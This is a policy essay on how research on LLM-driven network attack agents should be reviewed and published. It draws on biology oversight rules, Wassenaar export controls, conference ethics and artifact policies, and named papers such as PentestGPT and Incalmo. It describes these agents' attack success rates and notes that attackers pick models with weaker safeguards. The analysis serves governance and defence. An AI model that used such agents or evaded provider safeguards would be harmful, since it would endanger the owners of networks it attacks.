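The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all the earlier policies. It drops the list of pathogens but keeps a list of seven outcomes, which closely follow the seven experiments of 2012. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and recreating an extinct one. The U.S. government will not fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if it could also have serious consequences for society.

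Projects that only might fall into this category go through a review:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the project could produce one of the outcomes and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan.
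4. A single independent board for the whole government reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The plan sets out how the researchers will change the experiments to avoid a prohibited result. It also includes safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and its materials, controls on sharing information, and a warning to journal publishers before the researchers submit a paper.

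A researcher who finds that funded work may have exceeded the policy's limits must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Those who don't recognise and report it can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The institution can also be punished. Each year, the board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern.

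The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls this a "single, clear standard". But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede research on infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

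It is too early to know who was right. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a late-July notice, kept the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency had written its detailed requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a compliance page for researchers, still listed those requirements as pending in mid-November.

### When publication helps defenders more

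Biology's rules are based on the assumption that publishing some results would do more harm than good, whereas security researchers usually assume the opposite about publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps explain why both assumptions can be right.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. They gain most when the publication contains everything they need. The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. The balance matters more when the potential harm is larger.

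Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software helps defenders because the vendor can usually fix it and distribute the patch. Publishing how to make a virus may help them less, because they may have no way to protect people from it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine.

This reason for disclosure is weaker for attack agents, because no vendor can patch the poor passwords and carelessly shared files that cochise exploited. Publication can also warn people about a danger, but this benefit shrinks once the danger is well known. Defenders learned something new from the first papers on attack agents in 2023, but they learn much less from another working agent after the FBI and CISA warnings of late 2026.

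But attackers who already have a capable model and a basic scaffold may gain little from the release too. Defenders might also use the agent to find particular flaws that vendors can patch. So there is less reason to publish an agent than an ordinary flaw, but there isn't the same reason to withhold it as there is for a dangerous virus.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that another group will soon publish the same thing. They ask researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to decide. This is a good rule for work that nobody has released yet, since otherwise every author could justify publishing by pointing to the next one. They also apply it to work that has already been published, which is harder to accept. Copies of ARTEX will remain available whatever the next author does, so an estimate of the harm that author adds has to take them into account.

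They also warn against borrowing another field's conclusions. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and its critics also argued from computer security. One of two students who replicated the model objected that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month. That comparison made sense only if defenders against machine-written text could develop something like a patch in a month. The same caution applies to borrowing biology's publication policies for attack tools.

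### Which parts would transfer

A closed list of pathogens is easy to apply because researchers know which one they are working with. An attack agent is harder to list because its users can change the model it runs on. A threshold such as taking over a practice network without help would soon cover most new agents, since cochise can already do that with newer models. A short list of outcomes would last longer. It might include spreading from one network to another without instructions, or damaging physical equipment. Most academic agents would then need no special review, which helps if the aim is to examine a few cases properly.

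The NSABB wanted institutions to identify problems early because a finished manuscript leaves few good choices. Reviewing attack agents before the research begins would help too. Researchers could plan to use isolated targets, decide which logs to keep, and choose a licence before anyone downloads the code. But they couldn't say how capable the agent would be, and the models might improve while they were building it. Biology's rule that researchers must reassess their work when circumstances change suits agents better, since a new model would be such a change. However, a biologist can stop an experiment, while an author can't recall a scaffold that people have already copied, so the reassessment has to happen before release and consider future models.

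US agencies can enforce the biology policy because universities depend on federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must also screen projects funded by others, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. An equivalent policy for security would cover many American universities, but not the individual developer who released ARTEX or a company such as ThreatBook. It would also exclude most foreign universities, including TU Wien in Austria, where Happe and Cito developed cochise. Investigators have not linked any academic framework to a real attack, so a funding rule would mainly restrict university researchers, whose tools have the least known misuse.

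Biology policies can also control materials, because someone with a published method still needs a laboratory and, often, synthetic DNA. According to the Harvard page, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 2027. For an attack agent, the nearest equivalent is access to a model. Providers can screen the customers of hosted models, but attackers can choose models with weaker safeguards, as ARTEX's users often did.

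**The cost of misuse.** Happe and colleagues observe that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while running or copying an attack agent costs very little. They conclude that even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. DURC reviewers look for dangerous new knowledge, so they could easily approve an agent that contains none but carries out a familiar attack for a tenth of the price. The worst harms also differ. A pathogen experiment could cause a pandemic, which justifies stopping a project even when that outcome is unlikely, whereas most attacks with agents so far have caused smaller but more frequent harms. Reviewers would therefore need to estimate how many more attacks a release would cause, as well as how bad the worst one could be.

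**The speed of countermeasures.** Some parts of cyber defence move much faster than vaccine development, so a short delay in publication can be worthwhile if a vendor or security company is using it to prepare. But the biology board has 90 days to complete a review, and models are improving so quickly that if a board for attack tools took that long, the test results it was given could already understate what the agent would do with the latest model.

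The biology policy also treats designing a pathogen differently from creating one, a distinction that security can't copy. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new pathogens, unless a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. It applies when researchers propose to create what the software designed. Someone has to make a pathogen in a laboratory before its design can cause harm, whereas running an attack agent can itself be the attack. A rule that exempted code until someone used it would therefore exempt almost every release.

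### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried one form of legal control in the security field. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control lists. They wanted to limit the sale of spyware to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside, and a great many exploits do the latter. The countries controlled products specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology, meaning the technical knowledge, needed to develop it. They didn't control the software itself, so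 that people whose infected laptops crossed a border wouldn't become criminals.

Researchers objected most strongly after the United States proposed its own version of the rules in 2015. Under this proposal, an American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain a working exploit privately to that company, because doing so could have counted as exporting controlled technology. Happe and colleagues recount that researchers, bug-bounty platforms (which pay people for reporting flaws) and major vendors protested, and that the United States declined to implement the controls as written.

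In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries revised the text to exempt technical exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. They also narrowed the rule that had covered software for operating or communicating with intrusion software, so that it covered only software for "command and control" of intrusion software. The United States adopted a version only in 2021, with further exceptions, and it took effect in 2022.

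The drafters had described what spyware does, and defenders' tools do many of the same things. The 2017 exceptions named the activities that people wanted to protect. The exceptions would not clearly protect a researcher who shares an attack agent, because sending colleagues a general-purpose agent is neither reporting a particular flaw nor responding to an incident. Anyone drafting a rule for agents would need to find out what penetration testers, students and other researchers normally do, and check that the rule still allows it.

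Export controls can also make it harder to share an agent only with approved people than to publish it, even though publishing is riskier. The Wassenaar lists exempt software and technology that are already public, so a researcher may need a licence to send an agent privately to three trusted colleagues abroad but not to post it for everyone.

### Assessing dual use in security papers

Happe and colleagues propose applying DURC selectively. They suggest that certain high-consequence capabilities need oversight similar to biosafety levels, which require stronger containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Before researchers published a new security model, review boards with a specific mandate would judge how it might spread and be misused. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for example, researchers would test it only in isolated environments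 and not publish it openly.

This example is sensible but easy. The harder cases are agents such as cochise, which can take over a company-style network but contain little code and have obvious research value. A board that reviewed only the most extreme systems would not review them.

A structured dual-use assessment at submission would cover more papers at less cost. Authors would answer the same set of questions about each agent:

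- What can it do that the same model can't do in a basic scaffold?
- How much skill, money and access does a user need?
- Which defenders would use the release, and for what?
- How would the answers change with a better model?
- Which parts are the authors withholding, and who can still get them?

The 2026 biology policy has a mild version of this. It asks researchers to describe their precautions and review status in the cover letter if the journal wants those details there, and suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Assessment at submission has one advantage over early review because the agent exists and the authors can report measurements. The disadvantage, which the NSABB identified, is that the work is already finished and its authors want to publish.

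Critics can fairly object that the scope would be vague. Every attack agent is dual use, so all authors would give the same answer if asked only whether their work could be misused. Cautious officials may also apply a broad rule to less dangerous work. In biology, about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Specific questions and a short list of outcomes that trigger closer review would reduce this problem, though authors would still disagree about borderline cases.

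Even a committee of security researchers may also lack some of the expertise it needs. A reviewer who can assess an exploit may not know how to compare two models or estimate criminals' demand for a tool. The US biology board must include specialists in fields such as microbiology, law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity. A conference committee can't assemble such a group for every paper, but it could keep a small pool of outside advisers and consult them only about the few papers that meet the trigger.

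Some authors would also understate the risk to avoid the extra review. A conference could borrow the idea of audits from biology and check a random sample of the papers whose authors declared no concern. This would take less work than examining every submission and would show whether the form was working.

The most serious objection is that authors can post their work elsewhere, as many who build attack agents already do. In biology, a funding ban applies wherever researchers publish. Rejecting a conference paper doesn't protect anyone if the code is already online. Authors would therefore need to complete the assessment before posting a preprint, and a conference can require that only of people who still want to publish there.

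## What do the security conferences require?

Program chairs set a conference's rules in its call for papers and revise them every year. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS all have rules on research ethics, and USENIX Security and CCS also require authors to account for the code behind their papers. Most of the ethics rules deal with software vulnerabilities or people an experiment might affect. IEEE S&P's 2027 call is unusual in having a separate ethics rule for new attack tools.

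### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

In the 2000s, program committees were small enough to discuss every paper in one room, so reviewers could raise ethical worries there. Many of these worries concerned botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. Researchers disagreed about whether it was ethical to infiltrate a botnet to study it, since the computers' owners had not agreed to take part.

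That debate led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It gives four principles for research on information and communication technology:

- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, usually by asking for their informed consent.
- Beneficence means weighing the likely harms of the research against its benefits, and reducing the harms.
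- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open and accountable about the work.

Consent matters little when researchers test an agent only on their own machines. Beneficence matters more, because publishing the agent may help someone attack people who had no part in the research. Justice also matters, though it is easy to overlook. A bank with a large security team may benefit from a published agent, while a small clinic that can't test its own systems only bears the risk.

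The Menlo Report had little immediate effect on the conferences. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, the oldest from 1998. They found that USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to cite the Menlo Report, in 2022. Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

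The requirements followed a scandal over a paper that IEEE S&P had accepted for 2021, which became known as "hypocrite commits". Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed code changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to test whether its maintainers would notice. They did not ask the maintainers for consent, and did not understand at the outset that they were experimenting on people. The maintainers objected, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

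IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS followed in 2025. Nine interviewees cited "hypocrite commits" as a reason the conferences had become more sensitive to ethics, though one senior researcher called it only a catalyst. The old way of working also no longer suited the conferences, whose submissions more than doubled after 2020. The USENIX Security chairs formed its first committee by asking 15 experienced reviewers to look at any paper that worried their colleagues.

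By 2024, 22.3% of the papers at the four conferences mentioned ethics, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. Hantke and colleagues counted any paper that used at least one listed term, such as "ethical concerns", so the figure doesn't measure how carefully researchers considered ethics.

The botnet and kernel disputes were about harm that researchers might do during their experiments. An attack agent that stays on a laboratory network does no such harm. It becomes dangerous when researchers publish it. The committees can consider both kinds of harm, but they have more experience with harm done during experiments.

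### What happens to a flagged paper

A research ethics committee normally sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it, and it can only advise the program chairs.

Besides accepting a paper as it stands or rejecting it, the chairs can publish it with a statement about its ethics on the first page, as conferences have done with some controversial papers. NDSS did this in 2021 with a paper about tracking people through their browsers. Some interviewees liked the openness of these statements, while others thought they set a bad precedent by suggesting that good results excuse bad conduct. One interviewee pointed out that authors often share a preprint that lacks the statement. This would be a bigger problem with an attack agent, since people who download the code may never open the paper.

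Interviewees generally supported rejection as a last resort, after authors have had a chance to respond. They distinguished between problems that authors can still fix, such as failing to report a vulnerability to its vendor, and those they can't, such as mistreating participants. An unreleased attack agent is a fixable problem because its authors can agree to withhold the prompts or share the code only with approved researchers. If they have already posted everything with a preprint, the committee can no longer negotiate those limits.

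Two interviewees largely dismissed the objection that rejected authors will publish elsewhere. They said that papers published elsewhere have "basically no impact" and don't count towards an academic career. If so, rejection can deter researchers who care about their careers, though it can't contain code that is already public. The deterrent is also inconsistent, since one interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

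Some papers never reach the committee because technically minded reviewers don't notice an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested that the committee also check a random sample of papers. This could help with papers on attack agents, since a reviewer who works with offensive tools every day may see nothing unusual in another one.

The committees also get involved late. Three junior researchers wanted to consult them before starting a project, but at least four senior ones said the committees didn't have the capacity. One conference once offered such advice but stopped because few people used it, perhaps partly because the researchers who most need advice don't think about ethics early enough to ask.

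### The fight over mandatory ethics sections

One interviewee said that the worst problems come from papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". USENIX Security tried to reach those authors by requiring an ethics section in every paper for 2025. The rule surprised many authors. The first cycle had a rejection rate of over 20%, primarily because of missing ethics sections, according to Hantke and colleagues. A former program chair told them that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections, in which the chairs reject a paper without a full review.

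More than half of the interviewees said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. Supporters also said the section takes little effort, since authors whose work raises no ethical issues can say so in a few words.

Critics worried that authors would learn to satisfy the rule without thinking. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weak ones. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography, didn't need an in-depth discussion. Half complained that the same conference changes its guidelines every year.

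Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the sections mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. They warn that 20 interviews can't show how common each opinion is, and that people who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. One of the four researchers, Ben Stock, was a program co-chair of USENIX Security 2026, which required the sections, so the team had a stake in the question, though they report the criticisms at length.

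The interviews show what people think of the sections, but not whether the sections changed what anyone published. To find that out, researchers could compare similar papers from before and after the rule, counting how many authors withheld a dangerous component or warned an affected company.

### What USENIX asks about the decision to publish

In its guidelines for 2025, USENIX told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research. But it offered the guidelines as a starting point that authors didn't have to follow precisely.

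The next year's rules were stricter. In USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), the chairs required an appendix of up to one page that covered four things, unless the authors could justify another approach:

1. The stakeholders, meaning everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including the research team and society at large.
2. The impacts on each of them, considered under principles such as those of the Menlo Report. These include practical harms, such as lost money, and violations of rights.
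3. The mitigations, meaning what the authors did to reduce the harms, and which harms remain.
4. The decision, with reasons for doing the research and separate reasons for publishing it.

Stating separate reasons for publishing is useful when the research involves an attack agent. Authors can easily defend an experiment on their own machines, but that defence doesn't justify giving the agent to strangers. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that researchers may enable malicious actors by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities.

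USENIX also told authors not to choose a decision first and then look for an argument to support it. It said they could not rely on the ethics analysis in a similar earlier paper, because "what might have been ethical in the past may no longer be ethical". Researchers therefore can't justify releasing an attack agent just by pointing out that dozens of others already have. Models could do little with an agent in 2023, so releasing one then is a poor precedent for releasing one now.

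The guidelines were much firmer about vulnerabilities than about tools. Authors who found a vulnerability had to report it, normally to the vendor, as soon as they discovered it, and state whom they had told and what happened. USENIX could reject a paper if they hadn't reported the vulnerability before submitting and gave no convincing reason. For innovations that could do both good and harm, USENIX only told researchers to "think broadly" about the effects, from the choice of project through to publication. One of its examples was software analysis that finds vulnerabilities faster, which is close to what many attack agents do. USENIX didn't tell authors whom to warn about such work, what to withhold or how much risk was too much.

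USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics appendix voluntary for 2027, though the chairs strongly encourage it. They expect papers that use "established research approaches" to need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every paper and its implications, and may ask authors for more information.

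This seems a sensible response to the complaints from cryptographers, but it leaves the status of attack-agent papers unclear. Testing an agent on a practice network is already an established method, as the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit show. Releasing the agent can still carry substantial risk, which grows as models improve, so reviewers should judge these papers by their risk even when the method is familiar. USENIX wanted the mandatory appendix to reach the researchers who are least likely to write a voluntary one.

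### When authors must also share their code

USENIX made the ethics appendix voluntary but still requires an appendix on open science. In it, authors must list the artifacts reviewers need to evaluate the paper and explain how to get them. USENIX expects authors to make these artifacts public when it accepts the paper. Other researchers can then check the results, which is especially useful for agents because an agent's success varies with the model and from run to run.

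An author who wants to limit the harm from an attack agent may have to withhold some of the same files. USENIX has offered an exemption for this, but has changed it.

In 2026, the chairs accepted that authors might withhold an artifact to keep others from misusing it "before defenses are deployed". This wording suits an exploit, which authors can publish after the patch. A general-purpose attack agent has no such patch, so the wait has no obvious end. Reviewers who read the exemption strictly might decide that it doesn't cover the agent, while a generous reading could let authors withhold it forever.

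The 2026 rules were also unclear about what reviewers could see. According to the call for papers, acceptance depended on any artifact provided at submission remaining publicly available. Read literally, this meant that authors who showed reviewers their code had agreed to publish it, which gave cautious authors a reason to withhold it. But in a separate call for artifacts, USENIX recommended gated release for sensitive files, in which authors deposit the files in a permanent archive such as Zenodo and approve each request for access.

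Authors could withhold an artifact only if the reviewers accepted their reason. Otherwise, the authors had to share it or lose their place at the conference. USENIX gave zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no patch yet, as an example of something authors might be unable to share. Authors still had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive, and USENIX would withdraw the paper's acceptance if they restricted access to those files.

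The 2027 rules are clearer. USENIX now lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for withholding an artifact, without mentioning future defences. It still asks authors to show reviewers the artifacts if they can, and to mark the ones that will never become public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may use them. Reviewers can therefore check that an attack agent works as claimed even if its authors never release it.

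But USENIX doesn't define adversarial risk. Every attack agent carries some, so anyone submitting one could claim the exemption, and reviewers have no standard for rejecting the claim. A useful standard would be how much the agent outperforms the same model in a basic scaffold.

USENIX's 2027 call requires authors who withhold an attack agent to explain why, while those who release it need only provide a link and don't have to discuss the possible harm unless a reviewer asks. That makes release the easier choice, even if nobody at USENIX intended this. The chairs could correct this by also requiring a short explanation from anyone who releases an attack tool.

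USENIX's 2026 hosting rule also made release harder to undo. It required public artifacts to go into permanent archives because authors can delete projects from GitHub or personal websites. Permanent storage helps researchers repeat an experiment years later. But authors who expect to need some control over an agent would do better to start with restricted access, which keeps the files available but limits who can get them.

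### The rules at IEEE S&P

IEEE S&P's 2027 call requires anyone who develops new tools or technologies to discuss "in detail whether and how these tools could be used for harm". The rule specifically includes "new modes of attack", so it clearly covers attack agents. The previous year's call, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, had no similar requirement, and its ethics rules covered vulnerabilities and research on people.

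Every author must also fill in an ethics field when registering a paper. They may write "None", but IEEE S&P encourages them to explain how they reached that conclusion. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors add an ethics section to the published version, so both reviewers and readers can see it.

Attack-agent papers submitted to IEEE S&P have a second required field, in which anyone who uses or studies generative AI must disclose this and give reasons for it. Researchers could use the field to explain why they chose a particular model and to say whether its provider knew about the work, though the conference doesn't present it as a rule about attack tools.

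IEEE S&P also publishes a short summary of the reviews with each accepted paper, including any concerns that the authors haven't resolved. The authors may publish a reply. Reviewers who worry about the release of an agent could therefore state their concern publicly without rejecting the paper. However, interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that discussions of research ethics can contain details that nobody should publish.

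IEEE S&P is much more relaxed about code. It strongly encourages authors to share artifacts but doesn't require it, so they can withhold an attack agent without claiming an exemption. After accepting a paper, it offers an optional evaluation in which a separate committee tests the artifacts and awards badges to those that work or reproduce the results. The committee will evaluate an exploit whose release the authors have delayed, but not proprietary artifacts that they never intend to release, so those can't earn badges. In 2026, USENIX let authors apply for its equivalent badges even if they couldn't make the files public. This is a better arrangement for dangerous tools, because outsiders who can't inspect an agent have more need of an independent check.

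### The rules at CCS and NDSS

ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section only if a paper raises ethical concerns. Its examples are research involving human subjects, user data or real-world vulnerabilities. Research on an agent that attacks only a practice network fits none of these examples, but CCS tells authors to include the section if in doubt and refers them to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy for details.

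CCS's artifact rules require anyone who introduces a new system, library or tool to give reviewers access to it or justify withholding it. Reviewers may reject the paper if they can't evaluate its main contribution. Authors can justify withholding a tool by citing the risk of releasing "adversarial methods" prematurely. This justification has the same problem as USENIX's 2026 exemption, because it is unclear when releasing a general-purpose agent would stop being premature.

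ACM CCS suggests that authors who can't share everything provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts. Researchers who built an attack agent might share edited logs and the code that scores its attempts, but leave out the component that carries out attacks. Reviewers could then check how the researchers measured success, though not whether the agent would succeed again. CCS also threatens reviewers with removal and future bans if they copy or share an artifact without permission, which should make authors more willing to show them the full agent.

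CCS has a weaker public release requirement than USENIX. Authors should share their artifacts when this is legal, ethical and practical, but after acceptance CCS only encourages them to move the files to a permanent public archive.

NDSS has referred authors to the Menlo Report since at least 2025, and its ethics committee works much like those at USENIX and IEEE S&P. NDSS reviews artifacts after it decides on the paper. In the summer round for the 2026 conference, the *Call for Artifacts* gave authors two weeks from the paper decision on 2 July 2025 to submit their artifacts.

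Smaller conferences often borrow these rules. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, which will meet in Barbados in February 2027, adapted its ethics guidelines from IEEE S&P. Its *Ethics and Etiquette* covers vulnerabilities and research on people, but not attack tools. One junior researcher hoped that strict rules at the leading conferences would "trickle down" to others. These guidelines suggest that this does happen, but that borrowed rules can lack the newest parts of the original.

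### One attack agent under four sets of rules

Suppose a team has built an agent that takes over a practice network. The agent found no new vulnerabilities, and the experiment involved no human participants. The team wants to publish the design and the measurements but is unsure whether to publish the code.

| Conference | Must the team discuss possible misuse? | Must reviewers get the code? | Must the code become public? |
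|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Yes, in the ethics appendix | Yes, or the team explains why not | Yes, unless reviewers accept a reason for withholding it |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged, and reviewers may ask | Yes, or the team explains why not | Yes, unless it can't be shared, for example because of adversarial risk |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes, in detail | Encouraged | Encouraged |
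| ACM CCS 2026 | Only if the paper raises ethical concerns | Yes, or the team justifies withholding it | Expected where legal, ethical and practical |

None of these conferences requires or forbids publishing a dangerous agent. They differ mainly in what the team must explain. IEEE S&P requires the team to discuss how people could misuse the agent, but not to justify keeping the code private. USENIX Security 2027 requires a reason for keeping the code private, but the team may release the code without discussing misuse. USENIX Security 2026 was the only one of the four to require both explanations.

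If the agent found a real flaw during the research, IEEE S&P would require the team to report it to the vendor by the deadline for replying to the reviews, and USENIX's 2026 guidelines called for reporting it immediately. These rules would protect users of that one product but would not affect what the team did with the agent.

The requirements also don't directly address how an agent would perform with a stronger model. USENIX came closest in 2026, when it told authors to consider how publication might affect people "now and in the future". A careful team would have taken this to include attacks with next year's models, but it would have been easy to miss. Authors would be less likely to overlook a direct question about stronger models.

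The team could also post its paper and code online before the ethics committee saw either, since IEEE S&P, like USENIX, allows preprints during review. IEEE S&P asks authors not to advertise their results widely, but attackers who follow new releases could still find the code. To get the committee's advice before the code is public, a conference could ask teams submitting attack tools to withhold the code, but not the paper, until the chairs have decided.

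## What do authors release or withhold, and what does each choice protect?

Conference rules mostly let authors decide what to release, so the field's working norms are easier to see in what authors have published than in the rules. The broadest record is Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers on attack agents from 2023 to 2026.

### What the audit found

Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through the usual index and the rest among preprints. They assessed each paper on eleven dimensions, including what the authors said about dual use, how they contained their experiments, what they released, whether they advised defenders, and whether they reported contacting software vendors or model providers. One main coder sorted the papers into categories.

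Most papers (49, or 91%) described measures to keep the experiment itself from causing harm. Fewer addressed harm that might follow publication. Although 31 papers (57%) recognised that the work was dual use, only 8 (15%) reported a concrete step to reduce the risk.

The papers' release decisions fell into four groups:

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released code | 21 | 39% |
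| Published offensive prompts but no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or gated material for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about release | 23 | 43% |

Of the 31 papers that state a release decision, 27 made code or prompts public, and few withheld them for security reasons. The other 23 papers don't mention a decision. Some authors may have feared misuse, while others may have hoped to sell their agent, never tidied up the code, or posted it without mentioning it in the paper. Saying nothing may keep the code from attackers, but it also leaves other researchers unable to tell whether the code exists or is worth asking for.

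Papers that released material offered defensive advice more often than those that didn't, which counts against the idea that authors who publish their tools care less about defenders. But most of the papers that released nothing didn't discuss release at all. Only four deliberately withheld material, too few to show whether cautious authors give more or less advice.

The counts are small throughout, so if the coder had read two papers differently, the share that withheld material for security could have been 4% or 11% instead of 7%. Another reader might also disagree about what counts as a "concrete" mitigation. Having two people code all the papers independently would show how often such disagreements arise. Happe and Cito also publish their own agents, including cochise, so they were judging a practice they take part in.

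The audit also measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team that warned a model's provider by email but left this out of the paper would look the same as a team that warned nobody. The true share of authors who took precautions is therefore probably higher than 15%. Leaving precautions out of a paper still matters, because other researchers can't copy or criticise what they don't know about.

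Happe and Cito also wrote a checklist for ethics statements. In a later paper with Wachter, Happe and colleagues ask publication venues to require an assessment of how much a release helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether it can be reversed, and how easily people can use the agent. A checklist would probably help most with papers that don't state a release decision, since their authors would have to state one, even if it was easy.

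### Choices in named papers

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that plans a penetration test and writes the commands for a person to run. The team published its code (about 1,900 lines of Python) and its prompts (740 lines). Within nine months the project had more than 6,200 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, and the team reported working with companies including AWS, Huawei and ByteDance.

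The stars that Deng and colleagues treat as evidence of the tool's value show interest in it, but not whether its users are defenders. The release probably risked little at the time, because PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved six of seven easy practice machines and two of four medium ones, struggled with the hard ones, and needed a person throughout. However, the team eventually wanted to build a framework for people without in-depth security knowledge. Such a framework would help small organisations that can't afford a tester, but also the unskilled attackers who worried Culp.

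Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) withheld their agent's prompt from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested the agent on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that are already public but that some users haven't patched. Given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws within five attempts when it ran on GPT-4, and none when it ran on any of nine other models. The researchers told OpenAI before they published. OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt, so they described it only in general terms and offered it on request.

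The prompt was 1,056 tokens long, or roughly 800 words. The rest of the agent took 91 lines of code and used a public framework, so a skilled attacker could have written another prompt and built a similar agent. But in April 2024, OpenAI's model was the only one tested that worked, so anyone who rebuilt the agent had to run it where OpenAI could watch for abuse. The same request would protect less today, because attackers can choose among many capable models.

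Withholding the prompt also made the results harder for other researchers to explain, a problem Fang and colleagues had noticed in another team's work. That team's agent seemed to perform much worse than theirs. They suspected the prompt but couldn't tell, because the team hadn't released the details. Readers of Fang and colleagues' public paper have the same difficulty. If their suspicion is right, the prompt was worth protecting, but it is also the part that other researchers most need.

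Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) released everything from *Incalmo*, though their agent was much stronger. Incalmo, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built with Anthropic, has the model plan in broad steps, such as infecting a server, and leaves the details to specialised code. It captured at least one important asset in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best earlier system did so in 3 with the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model usage.

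Singer and colleagues gave three main reasons for releasing the code: dual-use security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, real attackers already use language models, and earlier researchers had released similar systems. The history of Metasploit doesn't establish that such tools help defenders more. Attackers do already use language models, but their alternatives matter only if they work about as well as the released code, and Singer and colleagues found that the earlier systems they tested mostly failed at this task. Those failures also weaken the argument from precedent, because they made the earlier systems less dangerous to release.

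To limit the harm, the researchers told leading model providers about their results so that the companies could watch for this kind of use. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reported that the built-in exploits would cover only known and safe vulnerabilities. The release therefore doesn't reveal any unknown flaws, but known flaws can do plenty of damage. The Equifax breach of 2017, which inspired one of the test networks, began with a flaw that had been public for two months.

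Incalmo also suggests how a team could release only part of an agent. In an earlier round of tests on ten networks, Singer and colleagues removed the component that turns broad steps into commands. Without it, none of the six models achieved any part of its goal, whereas with the full system they had at least partial success in nine networks. A team with results like these could publish the benchmark and most of the code but withhold the component that makes the attacks work. The tests used older models, though, and newer ones might manage without it.

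In the later tests, even small models with Incalmo succeeded in most of the networks. Anthropic said the toolkit showed one way that models could lower the barriers to complex attacks. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's o-series or GPT-5 models because a safeguard in the public service blocked the attacks. People who download Incalmo therefore still need a model they can use without the attacks being blocked, but it doesn't have to be a leading one.

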